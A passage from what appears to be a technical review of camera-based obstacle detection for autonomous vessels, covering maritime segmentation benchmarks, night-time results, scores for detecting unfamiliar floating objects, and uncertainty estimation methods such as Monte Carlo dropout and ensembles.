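$TP$ is the number of predicted masks $p$ that match a true mask $g$ of the same class with an IoU above 0.5. $FP$ is the number of predicted masks without a match, and $FN$ is the number of true masks without one. The score is the average over all classes.

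This test is strict for small objects. If the network shifts the mask of a 3-by-3-pixel buoy sideways by one pixel, six pixels overlap out of the twelve that either mask covers. The IoU is exactly 0.5, so the buoy counts as missed and the mask as a false positive. The same shift on a 30-by-30-pixel object gives an IoU of 0.94. Panoptic quality for very small obstacles was close to zero in the 2023 tests by Žust and colleagues, partly because of this sensitivity to small shifts.

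The winning panoptic score hardly changed between the two competitions, from 53.9 for MaskDINO in 2025 to 53.5 for M2F-DINOv3 in 2026. PanSR, which the organisers entered outside the ranking, scored 57.3. All three scored between 92 and 96 on water, sky and fixed obstacles, but on floating obstacles MaskDINO scored only 39.4, M2F-DINOv3 37.7 and PanSR 43.0.

A larger general-purpose encoder doesn't necessarily help with floating obstacles. When the MaskDINO team switched to DINOv3 for 2026, its score for water, sky and fixed obstacles rose from 92.3 to 94.9, but its score for floating obstacles fell from 39.4 to 30.9. The team suspects the old encoder benefited from earlier training on outlines of individual objects, which DINOv3 lacked.

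Žust and Kristan (2024) attribute many missed objects to how these networks choose candidates. Each network has a limited number of candidate slots, which it fills from the highest-scoring pixels. A ferry has thousands of such pixels and can fill so many slots that none are left for a nearby buoy. Their method, PanSR, instead predicts a centre for each object, so the ferry's size gives it no advantage over the buoy. It also confines each mask to the area around a predicted box, which stops one mask from covering two buoys that are far apart. But PanSR processes only 0.7 frames per second on a workstation graphics card.

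Panoptic quality is too strict a measure for collision avoidance alone. Žust and colleagues note that merging two neighbouring obstacles does little practical harm. When they ignored obstacle types and boundaries and counted everything except water and sky as an obstacle, the panoptic network Mask2Former reached an F1 score of 71.1, close to K-Net's 73.4.

### At night

LaRS has only 46 night images. If they are spread evenly, about 14 are in the test portion, so its rankings for night scenes are very unreliable. MULTIAQUA has a larger night test of 200 frames, all from one night on the Ljubljanica river in Slovenia. Muhovič and Perš trained networks on daytime pictures and tested them on these frames. The colour pictures were mostly too dark to label, so annotators worked from thermal images.

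A network that used only the colour camera had an mIoU of 94.3 by day and 38.2 at night, when its IoU for floating obstacles was 11.9. Adding thermal images and laser range measurements (lidar) raised the overall score but not the obstacle score, which was 10.9, because the network had learned from daytime images to rely on colour. Muhovič and Perš then ran every training example through the network twice, the second time with the colour picture blanked out. With this and a change to the decoder, the obstacle score rose to 37.3. Removing the colour picture at night raised it slightly, to 38.1, so the colour camera did not help that network in the dark.

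The 2026 competition gave similar results. The winner, GatedMemorySAM, scored an IoU of 78.8 for floating obstacles by day and 35.4 at night, and the other two entries scored 7.4 and 13.5 at night. IoU measures area, so a score of 35 doesn't mean that the network found 35% of the obstacles. The night scores also come from one river on one night. Still, the drop is so large that daytime scores are almost useless for predicting how well a camera-only system will work in the dark.

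### Which errors endanger the vessel

Sun glitter and wakes troubled early systems. Žust and colleagues later found that, among the difficult conditions in LaRS, networks did best in glitter, wakes and fog, and worst in rain, with a dirty lens, or among plants and debris. Mistaking glitter or a wake for an obstacle wastes time, and is dangerous mainly if the vessel swerves or the crew stops trusting the system.

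Moderate reflections also lowered scores only slightly, but heavy ones lowered them substantially, which probably helps explain why rivers were harder than the sea. If a network mistakes a reflected pier for an obstacle, the boat can stop unnecessarily. It is more serious if the network mistakes a real object for part of the reflections around it.

Fog may be more dangerous than F1 scores indicate, because F1 counts only floating obstacles and doesn't penalize a network for labelling a coastline as water. Žust and colleagues show a scene with slight fog in which several networks, including K-Net, labelled a large landmass as water. In three foggy MODS sequences, all the networks that Bovcon and colleagues examined missed a large part of the distant land. When networks misplaced the water's edge in MODS, they put it too far away about 90% of the time, so the mask showed open water where there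 was land or a pier. Both datasets score the water's edge separately, and that score matters as well as F1 when choosing a network for a vessel. A good chart reduces the danger, but it won't show a newly moored barge.

Even the best 2025 networks have trouble with thin structures such as ropes and poles. A rope can foul a propeller even though it covers few pixels. MODS doesn't count errors inside its "ignore" regions, which cover objects that fit badly into a box, such as mooring ropes running diagonally across the picture.

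Very small obstacles cause the most misses. WaSR found at least 98% of MODS obstacles larger than 900 pixels but only 73% of those under about 250. Inside the danger zone, it found 56% of these tiny obstacles, and 72% of its tiny detections there were false. A planner therefore can't rely on tiny detections close to the boat, but it can't ignore them either, since one might be a swimmer's head. F1 gives a swimmer and a mooring buoy the same weight, although hitting them has very different consequences.

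No comparable figure exists for rocks or other objects seen through shallow water. None of the 19 scene labels in LaRS marks them, and the three classes handle them poorly. A rock half a metre down is harmless to a kayak but dangerous to a yacht, and labelling its pixels as water, sky or obstacle doesn't record its depth.

### What the scores say about unknown obstacles

None of the three datasets reserves a type of obstacle for testing. The standard training images for MODS come from the same boat as the test images but were recorded at other times. LaRS keeps all images from one sequence together in either the training or the test set, but boats, buoys and swimmers appear in both sets. MULTIAQUA separates day from night, river from sea, and easy scenes from difficult ones. A high score on any of them therefore shows that a network finds obstacles in general, but not that it would find a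 type absent from its training.

In an experiment by Žust and colleagues, unfamiliar scenes caused far more additional false detections than additional missed obstacles. They trained K-Net on MaSTr1325, which has only sea scenes, and tested it on LaRS. Recall was 70%, compared with 80% after training on LaRS, and precision was 28% instead of 68%. The network made about 178 false detections for every 100 real obstacles, up from 39.

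For unfamiliar objects, the closest evidence is how often Mask2Former labelled each type in LaRS as water:

| Type | Share of all floating obstacles in LaRS | Share that Mask2Former labelled water |
|---|---|---|
| Boat or ship | 69.4% | 16.3% |
| Buoy | 12.2% | 31.4% |
| Other | 5.0% | 27.2% |
| Row boat | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Swimmer | 3.7% | 13.6% |
| Animal | 3.6% | 36.9% |
| Paddle board | 1.6% | 1.9% |
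| Float | 0.2% | 0% |

The network did not miss rare types of obstacle most often, so familiarity alone does not determine what it detects. It labelled very few paddle boards as water, although they are rare, but it missed almost a third of the buoys, the second most common type. The test included 20 floating platforms, and at most 28 others were available for training. The network classified only one of the 20 correctly, but it labelled 13 as fixed obstacles and none as water, so a vessel would have avoided at least those 13.

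Size probably explains much of this pattern. Buoys and animals are often small, while a paddle board usually carries a standing person. This explanation fits the PIDNet-S team's analysis of its errors on LaRS, which found that most of the missed obstacles were small or of rare types, in unusual light. But that finding doesn't separate the effect of rarity from that of size. Also, even the "other" class consists of objects that annotators labelled as obstacles for training.

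Mask2Former also left 17% of the "other" objects without any label, because its confidence was too low for every class. These unlabeled areas are not marked as water, so a cautious planner can treat them as obstacles.

On this evidence, a network would probably find a container floating high in the water, which looks rather like a floating platform, even without training on containers. A container floating level with the surface is more like the small, low objects that networks often miss even after training on them.

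## Scoring objects and pixels that fit no known class

An anomaly score can show that an object is unusual even when the software has labelled it "water" or "boat". Researchers developed many of these scores for software that classifies whole photographs, then adapted them to detectors, which need a score for each box, and to segmentation networks, which need one for each pixel.

### Scores from the detector's outputs

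The simplest score uses the softmax confidences $\sigma(x)_i$ for the raw scores $x$:

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_i \sigma(x)_i$$

The largest confidence is known as the maximum softmax probability. The anomaly score is close to 0 when one class is far ahead of the others and rises as the classes draw level. The energy score uses the same raw scores but also reflects their overall size:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{x_j}$$

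Suppose a detector for boats, buoys and swimmers gives one object the raw scores (8, 1, 0) and another (3, −4, −5). "Boat" leads "buoy" by 7 and "swimmer" by 8 in both cases, so both objects get a top probability of 0.9988 and the softmax score can't separate them. Their energies are about −8.0 and −3.0. A higher energy means less evidence for any known class, so a threshold of −5 would accept the first object and flag the second.

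The flagged object could be a container, or it could be a ferry so distant or hazy that the network found little evidence of anything. A container that looks enough like a boat could produce raw scores as high as a real boat's, and then neither score would flag it.

Energy doesn't always do better than softmax in practice. Martinez-Seras, Del Ser and colleagues (2024) compared several scores in *On the Inherent Robustness of One-Stage Object Detection against Out-of-Distribution Data*, using YOLOv8, a common detector that they had trained on 20 classes of everyday objects. Softmax did best among the scores based only on outputs, possibly because YOLOv8 scores each class separately and discards boxes whose top score is low. When one class dominates, the energy is almost exactly minus the top raw score, so it adds little information beyond what YOLOv8 has already used to discard boxes.

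### Comparing features with the training data

A detector reduces hundreds of feature values to a few class scores, and signs that an object is unusual can disappear along the way. Distance scores therefore compare the features themselves with those of the training objects. FMap, the method that Martinez-Seras and colleagues propose, collects the features of every training object that the detector labelled correctly. It keeps each class separate, groups the features into clusters and stores the average of each cluster, called a centroid. A new detection with features $z$ and predicted class $c$ gets the score

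$$s(z) = \min_k \lVert z-\mu_{c,k} \rVert$$

where $\mu_{c,k}$ is centroid number $k$ of that class. FMap sets its thresholds so that 95% of the correctly detected training objects pass. It does this separately for each of the three scales at which YOLOv8 draws boxes, because the features at different scales are not comparable.

The number of centroids per class affects which objects look unknown. Suppose the class "boat" contains equal numbers of kayaks, with values near 2 on some feature, and ferries, with values near 10. A single centroid would lie at about 6, so a container with the value 6 would look like a typical boat, while every real boat would be about 4 away from the centroid. With centroids near 2 and 10, the container would be about 4 away from the nearest one, and each boat would be very close to one of them. In the tests, using more centroids reduced the number of unknown objects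 that received a known label, but it also lowered the detector's average precision on known objects.

The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how much each feature normally varies:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for the class, and the matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each training feature varies and how the features vary together. A difference of 2 counts much more in a feature that is nearly constant among boats than in one that varies widely.

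Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BAM*, use limits on neuron activations instead. Their monitor reads 1,024 neurons near the output of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the picture and then classifies each one. For every cluster of training features, it records the lowest value $a_i$ and the highest value $b_i$ of each neuron. These limits define an activation box $B$, which has one dimension per neuron and is unrelated to the bounding box in the picture. The distance from a new detection to the activation box is

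$$d(z,B) = \sum_i \max(a_i - z_i,\; 0,\; z_i - b_i)$$

If an activation box limits two neurons to 0–4 and 1–3, the activations (5, 2) lie a distance of 1 outside it. Wu and colleagues widen the boxes until they hold 95% of the known objects. The monitor then flags any detection that falls outside all the boxes of its predicted class. On one driving dataset, this added 0.3 milliseconds to a processing time of 40.8 milliseconds. On a more varied dataset, where the class "car" alone needed 7,000 boxes, it added 9 milliseconds to 85.

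Feature-based and output-based scores can complement each other. In one test, Martinez-Seras and colleagues flagged an object as unknown if either softmax or a feature distance indicated that it was. This reduced the number of unknown objects mislabelled as known from 123 to 79, but it also lowered average precision on known objects in the same photographs from 0.45 to 0.37.

### Training with synthetic outliers

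The scores described so far work with a detector that is already trained. Engineers can also train a detector to give unknown objects high scores, but this requires examples of such objects. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) creates artificial ones. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each known class, draws random points from it and keeps the least likely ones. Training then raises the energy of these points and lowers that of real objects, so the detector learns a boundary around the known classes without needing pictures of unknown objects such as containers.

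Wu and colleagues object that a single Gaussian describes a class badly if its features form several clusters, as in the kayak and ferry example. They compared VOS with activation boxes by training detectors on driving scenes and testing them on photographs of other objects. They set each monitor to accept 95% of the known objects and measured how many unknown objects it also accepted.

With one type of detector trained on BDD100K, a varied collection of American driving scenes, VOS accepted 42% to 54% of the unknown objects as known, depending on the test photographs, and activation boxes accepted 31% to 48%. With the same type of detector trained on KITTI, another driving collection, VOS accepted 8% to 19% and activation boxes 2% to 5%. Activation boxes did better in 16 of the 18 comparisons overall. But the training data made more difference than the method, so these figures are a poor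 guide to how a detector trained on harbour scenes would perform.

Wu and colleagues treat known objects as the positives, so they call an unknown object that the monitor accepts as known a "false positive". For a vessel, this error could mean missing an unfamiliar object. The false alarms are the 5% of known objects that the monitor rejects. With ten familiar boats in view at ten frames a second, that is five false flags every second, before any smoothing over time.

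A threshold chosen for one kind of scene may also fail in another. Martinez-Seras and colleagues report that VOS found 14% of the unknown objects in a set of everyday photographs when its threshold came from driving scenes, and 35% when the threshold came from the test photographs themselves. Developers can't tune a ship's detector this way for unknown objects it hasn't yet encountered.

### No box, no score

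All the detection scores above can identify an unknown object only if the detector has already mistaken it for a known one, a limitation that Martinez-Seras and colleagues state outright. If the detector draws no box around the container, there is nothing to score. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes but makes the detector less precise on known objects. A score for the whole image needs no box, but a small object hardly changes it.

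The size of this gap shows in a test on 897 everyday photographs containing 2,533 known and 2,658 unknown objects. Martinez-Seras and colleagues list these results for detectors based on Faster R-CNN:

| Method | Share of unknown objects found | Share of "unknown" boxes that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 15% | 19% |
| Energy | 17% | 17% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 12% | 21% |
| VOS | 16% | 18% |
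| UnSniffer | 41% | 22% |

UnSniffer learns how much a region looks like an object of any kind, and this changes which boxes the detector keeps. That more than doubled the share of unknown objects found, while the choice among the other four methods made little difference. The detector with the softmax score gave 588 unknown objects a known label. If the share found is measured against all unknown objects, as is usual, more than 60% of them were neither flagged as unknown nor given a known label, presumably because the detector drew no usable box around them.

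The same gap appears at sea. Kiefer, Kristan and colleagues (2022), in *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023*, analysed a competition in which detectors had to draw boxes around the obstacles in MODS. All the methods missed mooring posts, even when they appeared large in the image. Detectors did noticeably better on people and boats, which are common in general photo collections, than on objects found only in marine scenes. Kiefer and colleagues suggest this is because the detectors were trained on those collections. The third-place team, for example, trained on everyday photographs and merged every category irrelevant to the sea into "others".

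The winning detector's F1 over the whole image was 0.40 ignoring labels and 0.27 counting only correctly labeled detections as correct. It was often the only detector to find low-contrast objects, but it also produced the most false boxes on reflections. An anomaly score could have helped with some of the wrong labels, but not with the mooring posts.

### Looking for objects of any class

One remedy is to search the detector's internal features for objects it missed. Martinez-Seras and colleagues combine the channels of the sharpest feature map into a single image that shows where activity is high. They then draw a box around each connected bright region and keep the most promising boxes. This method found more unknown objects but sharply reduced precision. In the mixed photographs, only about one in ten of the "unknown" boxes was correct. The share could be even lower at sea, because waves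 also have strong edges.

Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024), in *UNCOVER*, instead trained a fast detector for cars to estimate how much of each predicted box $b$ contains objects of any class. They call this the occupancy:

$$t = \frac{|b \cap \bigcup_i g_i|}{|b|}$$

The $g_i$ are the boxes that annotators drew around real objects, and the vertical bars denote area. If 60 pixels of a 100-pixel box lie on labelled objects, the occupancy is 0.6, even if the box straddles two boats and fits neither. In that case, a measure of how well the box fits would be low. The detector keeps a box with weak class scores if its estimated occupancy is high enough, and labels it unknown. Schmarje and colleagues also added everyday photographs to the training data and grouped everything outside the driving categories into one class.

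The detector found 59% of the small obstacles in a set of pictures of cargo lost on roads when it used occupancy, and 49% when it used its built-in object score. In the city scenes of Cityscapes, it found only 16% of the unknown objects, many of which were small and partly hidden. Both tests allowed 100 "unknown" boxes per picture, far more than a vessel could act on.

Schmarje and colleagues reduced false detections by an average of 18% using a depth map, which shows how far away each pixel is. Their filter removes boxes around road markings and shadows because the surface there is flat. It would probably help less at sea, since waves aren't flat. The filter also has no effect at long range, where a ship most needs to tell a container from a wave crest.

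### Scoring every pixel

Segmentation networks don't need boxes, so a pixel-level score avoids the gap altogether. A common choice is entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

If a network gives a pixel probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for water, sky and obstacle, the entropy is 0.11. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Entropy measures only the network's uncertainty, so if the network is confident that a container floating level with the surface is water, the container's pixels score as low as those of the water around it.

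Much of the work on such scores concerns roads. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (Reichard, Brasch and colleagues, 2025) presents Clipomaly, a method that uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Clipomaly compares each pixel's features with the names of the known classes and computes the entropy as a measure of uncertainty. It grows an unknown region from the most uncertain tenth of the pixels and a known region from the most certain tenth. It then searches for a word that fits the unknown region, such as the name of an animal, adds that word to the list of classes, and labels the picture again.

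When set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels in 60 road photographs, the best version of Clipomaly also flagged 15% of the ordinary ones. A lighter version flagged 27%, and a rival method, UNO, flagged 9%. These percentages are false-alarm rates, unlike those of Wu and colleagues, because this test treats anomalies as the positives. In a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 9% is about 190,000 pixels, and a container covering 20 pixels would not stand out among them.

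Clipomaly's first step may also suit roads better than open water, because it selects the most uncertain tenth of every picture, even one of an empty sea. The search for a matching word might then reject that region, but tests on photographs chosen for their anomalies can't show how often it would.

Pixel-level methods are also slow. Schmarje and colleagues found that two of them, PEBAL and RPL, processed about three frames per second, while their own detector processed 26. But when RPL and the detector used the same extra training photographs, RPL found 70% of the lost cargo and the detector found 50%. Schmarje and colleagues think RPL may have an advantage with small objects near the horizon, which ships need to detect.

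### Prompting a detector with words

An open-vocabulary detector takes a list of words at run time and looks for objects that match them. An operator could add "shipping container" to the list without collecting any training images. This method suits hazards that are rare but easy to name, and helps less with objects that nobody thought to list. Reichard and colleagues also warn that a longer list can make the labels ambiguous and reduce accuracy on the known classes.

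Schmarje and colleagues asked a language model to suggest objects a car might encounter, then gave the list to two open-vocabulary detectors. Grounding DINO found 74% of the lost cargo, more than their own detector, but was too slow for real-time use. YOLO-World was fast enough but found only 34%, and its false-positive rate on the road surface was more than five times their own detector's.

Both did much worse on floating drink cans. Aljundi, Elemam and colleagues (2026), in *CANSURF*, tested them without further training on 900 pictures in which cans filled less than 5% of the frame. They also tested ordinary YOLOv11 detectors. Their precision and recall figures give these counts:

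| Detector | Found per 100 cans | False detections per 100 cans | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World, text prompts | 20 | 23 | 76 |
| Grounding DINO, text prompts | 20 | about 200 | 1.9 |
| YOLOv11, trained on cans in general | 4 | 9 | 134 |
| YOLOv11, trained on CANSURF | 90 | 10 | 134 |
| The same detector, run on enlarged tiles | 93 | 46 | 5.8 |

Adding synonyms such as "soda can" and "beverage can" raised YOLO-World's recall by only about 5%, so vocabulary was probably not the main difficulty. The detector trained on thousands of cans, none of them afloat, did even worse than the prompted detectors. The cans' small size and the look of the water seem to matter more.

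The 90% figure may be too high, because frames from the same videos appear in both the training and the validation data. Aljundi and colleagues also shot their own footage mostly in swimming pools, with cans no more than 13 metres away. The open sea is a harder background, and a shipping container a kilometre away covers as few pixels as one of these cans. Grounding DINO dates from 2023 and YOLO-World from 2024, so newer models may do better.

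### What has been tried on marine scenes

Text-prompted detectors have been tested on both roads and water, but the results above for activation boxes, VOS, occupancy and pixel-level anomaly scores all come from driving scenes or everyday photographs. These results show that the methods can work, but the false-alarm rates from roads can't be carried over to the sea, because roads have no waves, wakes or sun glitter.

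Feature comparison has come closer to a proper marine test. Kitware (2024), a software company, trained a detector on eight classes from the Singapore Maritime Dataset, leaving out buoys, then tested it on pictures containing them. A second component, an extreme value machine, judged whether each detection was new by comparing its distance from known examples with the usual distance between those examples and other classes. A poster on the same work (Kitware, 2024) shows the detector labelling a buoy as a vessel while the novelty score is high. A monitor needs that high score to catch the wrong label. Kitware also reports that fog, new lighting and new viewpoints didn't cause errors in novelty detection.

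This evidence is encouraging but small in scale. Some classes had as few as five examples, and the cameras were on shore. The detector had already drawn a box around the buoy in the poster, so that example doesn't test the harder case of an object the detector misses.

In *Identifying novel vessel classes with OOD methods*, Ward, Borden and colleagues (2021) studied ship types missing from a classifier's training data. They used synthetic overhead images, in which a hull's whole outline is visible and the horizon never hides anything. A classifier also has to label every image it receives, so the missing-box problem doesn't arise. The study is therefore much more relevant to whether software can recognise an unfamiliar type of ship than to whether a ship's camera can find an unfamiliar obstacle.

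*MarUCOD* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses the missing boxes in a real-time system for military surveillance of the sea. The system runs a detector at a low confidence threshold to box anything resembling an object. A segmentation network then removes boxes on coastal land, and a clustering step sorts the remaining boxes into known and unknown objects. Yoon and colleagues report a high detection rate for unknown objects, few false detections, and better results than the methods they compared it with.

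The order of the steps makes sense for a vessel too, since the low threshold recovers objects that a normal detector would discard. But the land filter can't remove boxes on wave crests, so the clustering step has to deal with those. The filter could also discard a real obstacle before the novelty check, for example if the segmentation network merges a moored barge with the shore behind it.

*Open-set marine object instance segmentation with prototype learning* (Karimi, 2024) builds the novelty check into a network that outlines each object. The network learns a prototype, similar to a centroid, for each known class, and training pulls objects of that class towards it. Another module uses the uncertainty of examples with low class probabilities to estimate the probability that an object is unknown. Karimi reports that the network distinguishes unknown objects accurately and remains competitive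 on known ones. Because it relies on low probabilities, it would probably have the most trouble with an unknown object that closely resembles a known class.

Software can also look for floating objects without being trained on any. *Unidentified Floating Object Detection in Maritime Environment* (Venkatrayappa, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) relies on the way water repeats itself in an image. The software describes each picture with a visual dictionary, a set of small patterns that combine to reproduce the parts of the picture that resemble one another. An earlier version, *Unidentified Floating Object detection in maritime environment using dictionary learning* (2020), learns these patterns with an algorithm called K-SVD. Subtracting the reproduced picture from the original leaves noise and anything that doesn't repeat, such as a float. The method works on single images from a video stream.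 Venkatrayappa and colleagues note that many older techniques need a collection of frames and are too slow for real-time use.

The last step separates objects from noise with an a contrario model, which keeps only structures that noise would hardly ever produce by chance. In its usual form, the model accepts a region if

$$N \cdot P \le \varepsilon$$

where $N$ is the number of regions tested, $P$ is the probability that noise alone would look at least as structured, and $\varepsilon$ is the number of false detections that the engineer will tolerate per picture. With 10,000 regions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a region must have a probability of one in a million or less. At ten frames a second, that still allows an average of one false detection every ten seconds.

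Venkatrayappa and colleagues demonstrated the method on videos of varied maritime scenes. The method doesn't use a list of classes, so it could in principle detect a container as readily as a buoy. But the limit on false detections holds only for clutter that behaves like the assumed noise. A breaking crest or a patch of foam is a real structure that may not repeat elsewhere in the picture, so the method can flag it however small $\varepsilon$ is.

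## Uncertainty estimates and whether they can be trusted

An anomaly score ranks detections from ordinary to strange, but it doesn't measure how likely a detection is to be wrong. Among detections with an energy of −5, one in a hundred might be wrong, or one in three. Uncertainty estimates are meant to give the navigation system that probability.

### Noise and ignorance

A detector may give "boat" and "buoy" similar scores for different reasons. The object may be a few grey pixels in haze that even an experienced lookout couldn't identify from the same picture. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the image, so more training data would not remove it. Or the object may be a container in sharp focus that resembles nothing in the training images. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned, and training on pictures of containers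 would reduce it.

A single set of confidences can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because 0.5 for "boat" and 0.5 for "buoy" could result from either. The usual remedy is to compute several predictions for the same image and check whether they differ.

### Several answers to one image

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's neurons at each step, so that the network doesn't depend on just a few of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs each image through the network $T$ times, with different neurons off each time. In theory, each pass approximates a sample from the many networks that would fit the training data about equally well. The passes should agree on an image if the training data are enough to determine the answer.

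If pass $t$ gives an object the class probabilities $p_t$, the software averages them and computes the entropy of the average, known as the predictive entropy:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c$$

This measures the total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the single passes leaves the mutual information, which measures how much the passes disagree:

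$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

For the hazy object, every pass might give 0.5 to each class. The predictive entropy and the entropy of each pass are then both 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. For the container, half the passes might give "boat" 0.99 and the other half "buoy" 0.99. The average is still 0.5 for each class and the predictive entropy is still 0.69, but each pass has an entropy of only 0.06, so the mutual information is 0.64. The method fails if all the passes make the same mistake, because both measures stay close to zero if every pass gives "boat" 0.99.

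With a detector, the software also has to match boxes that belong to the same object across passes. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) groups them by position and class. If a container gets a box in only three of twenty passes, the detection is at least suspect. A container that never gets a box has neither an uncertainty estimate nor an anomaly score.

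An ensemble replaces the repeated passes with several networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights and with the training images in a different order. Their outputs go into the same formulas. Mielke (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Single Stage Object Detection*, compared ensembles with dropout in YOLOv8 on everyday photographs with added noise, blur and weather effects. Ensembles were more robust and estimated epistemic uncertainty better, while dropout worked only at high rates in the last part of the network. Mielke also notes that networks with quite different weights can compute the same function, so agreement within an ensemble may be weaker evidence of a reliable prediction than it seems.

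Both methods multiply the amount of computation. If one pass takes 40 milliseconds, twenty in a row take 0.8 seconds, during which a ship making 15 knots moves about six metres. That delay matters much less on a ship than on a car. On a small boat, the computer's power and memory are likely to be more limiting than the delay.

Other methods need only one pass. In loss attenuation, the network predicts a variance $\sigma^2$ along with the position $\mu$ of each box edge, and training minimises

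$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

where $y$ is the true position. A larger variance softens the penalty for a large error, but the second term makes it costly to predict a large variance everywhere. The network therefore learns to reserve it for edges that are hard to place. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, note that these variances go together with distance, poor image quality and partly hidden objects. They are estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, and nothing in the formula teaches the network what to predict for a kind of object it has never seen.

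Evidential learning tries to distinguish ambiguous objects from unknown ones. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, so 50 units each for "boat" and "buoy" would indicate an ambiguous object, while one unit each would indicate an unknown one. Müller and colleagues point out that such methods need special loss functions or changes to the network.

### Weak warnings on unfamiliar images

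*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) tested six methods, including ensembles, dropout and evidential learning, on artificial data designed to show whether uncertainty rises where evidence is lacking. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets, but none of the neural-network methods consistently reflected the lack of evidence for out-of-distribution points in their uncertainty estimates. Because the data were synthetic, messy photographs can't have caused this failure.

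Müller and colleagues found a similar weakness in detectors. They trained three detectors on everyday photographs, then tested them on images increasingly different from the training set, ranging from scenes in bad weather to sketches and tattoos. Accuracy fell sharply, while predictive entropy rose only slightly. The rise was consistent, so averaging over many detections might reveal it, but it is a poor basis for an alarm about one object.

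Entropy varied less in YOLOv8 and RT-DETR than in Faster R-CNN, which Müller and colleagues take as a hint of built-in overconfidence. The way they measured entropy may also contribute to the difference. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR score each class separately, so they averaged the entropy over all 80 classes. An object that scored 0.5 for two classes and near zero for the other 78 would have an average entropy of only 0.017. Averaging would lower the value much less in a marine detector with eight classes.

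### The SHIPS study

In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) tried these ideas on pictures of vessels. They were working on GreenHopper, a vessel meant to cross the Limfjord at Aalborg autonomously. The earlier detector distinguished only ships and buoys, and the new network was meant to give a finer label and a usable measure of uncertainty.

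The SHIPS dataset has about 14,000 labelled pictures of single objects in seven classes: red buoys, green buoys, people and kayaks, commercial vessels, leisure craft, sailing boats with sails up, and sailing boats with sails down. The pictures come from the group's own recordings, the Singapore Maritime Dataset, online videos of the Limfjord and general photo collections. More than a quarter show commercial vessels, and about 5% show green buoys.

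Becktor and colleagues combined Monte Carlo dropout with virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), the training method that gives artificial outliers a high energy. Each pass switched off 10% of the neurons, and ten passes offered the best balance of performance and speed. They also tried logit normalisation, which changes the training loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/(\tau\lVert f\rVert)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i/(\tau\lVert f\rVert)}}$$

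Here $f_i$ is the raw score for class $i$, $y$ is the correct class, $\lVert f\rVert$ is the overall size of the raw scores and $\tau$ is a constant. Ordinary training can keep lowering the loss on a correctly classified picture by making all the raw scores larger, which inflates the confidence. Dividing the scores by their overall size means that scaling them up no longer lowers the loss.

The tests for unknown objects used six standard outlier sets: surface textures, house numbers, a varied collection of scenes and three other sets of scene images. The table gives the results for networks trained on SHIPS. Both error rates are called FPR95 in the literature.

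| Method | Accuracy on known classes | Outliers accepted when 95% of known objects pass | Known objects flagged when 95% of outliers are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 97.6% | 54.7% | 48.6% |
| VOS | 97.6% | 32.3% | 44.2% |
| VOS and dropout | 97.3% | 30.6% | 39.4% |
| Logit normalisation | 96.9% | 87.4% | 66.4% |
| All three | 96.7% | 76.3% | 62.5% |

VOS accounted for most of the reduction in accepted outliers, and ten dropout passes contributed less than two percentage points. Even the best combination had to flag about two in five familiar objects to catch 95% of the outliers, which would mean constant alarms on a busy fjord.

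Adding logit normalisation to VOS and dropout cut the share of outliers accepted from 22.9% to 11.9% on CIFAR10, a standard set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, but raised it from 30.6% to 76.3% on SHIPS. The CIFAR10 results would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a method for the ship's classifier. Becktor and colleagues suspect the problem lies in the SHIPS dataset, which is small, dominated by certain vessel types, and short of buoys and people, but they left the cause open.

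Disagreement between passes, measured by mutual information, gave some indication of errors and outliers with VOS. Over ten passes, misclassified SHIPS objects had about seven times the mutual information of correctly classified ones, and outliers had about 4.5 times that of known objects. After training with logit normalisation on CIFAR10, however, outliers had less mutual information than known objects, so an alarm triggered by high values would have missed them. Most papers treat mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, though Becktor and colleagues list it among their aleatoric measures.

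The study can't show how well a ship would notice an unfamiliar obstacle. Its network classifies objects that a person or another program has already cropped from the image, so it doesn't have to find them. None of the six outlier sets is marine. A floating container would probably be harder to recognise as unknown than a house number, because it is surrounded by water and has straight edges like a hull. The study also calls its networks well calibrated, but its results tables give no calibration error.

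### When a confidence counts as right

To measure a classifier's calibration, the match between its confidence and its share of correct answers, *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift* (2021) uses the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into $M$ bins by confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

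$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and conf is their average confidence.

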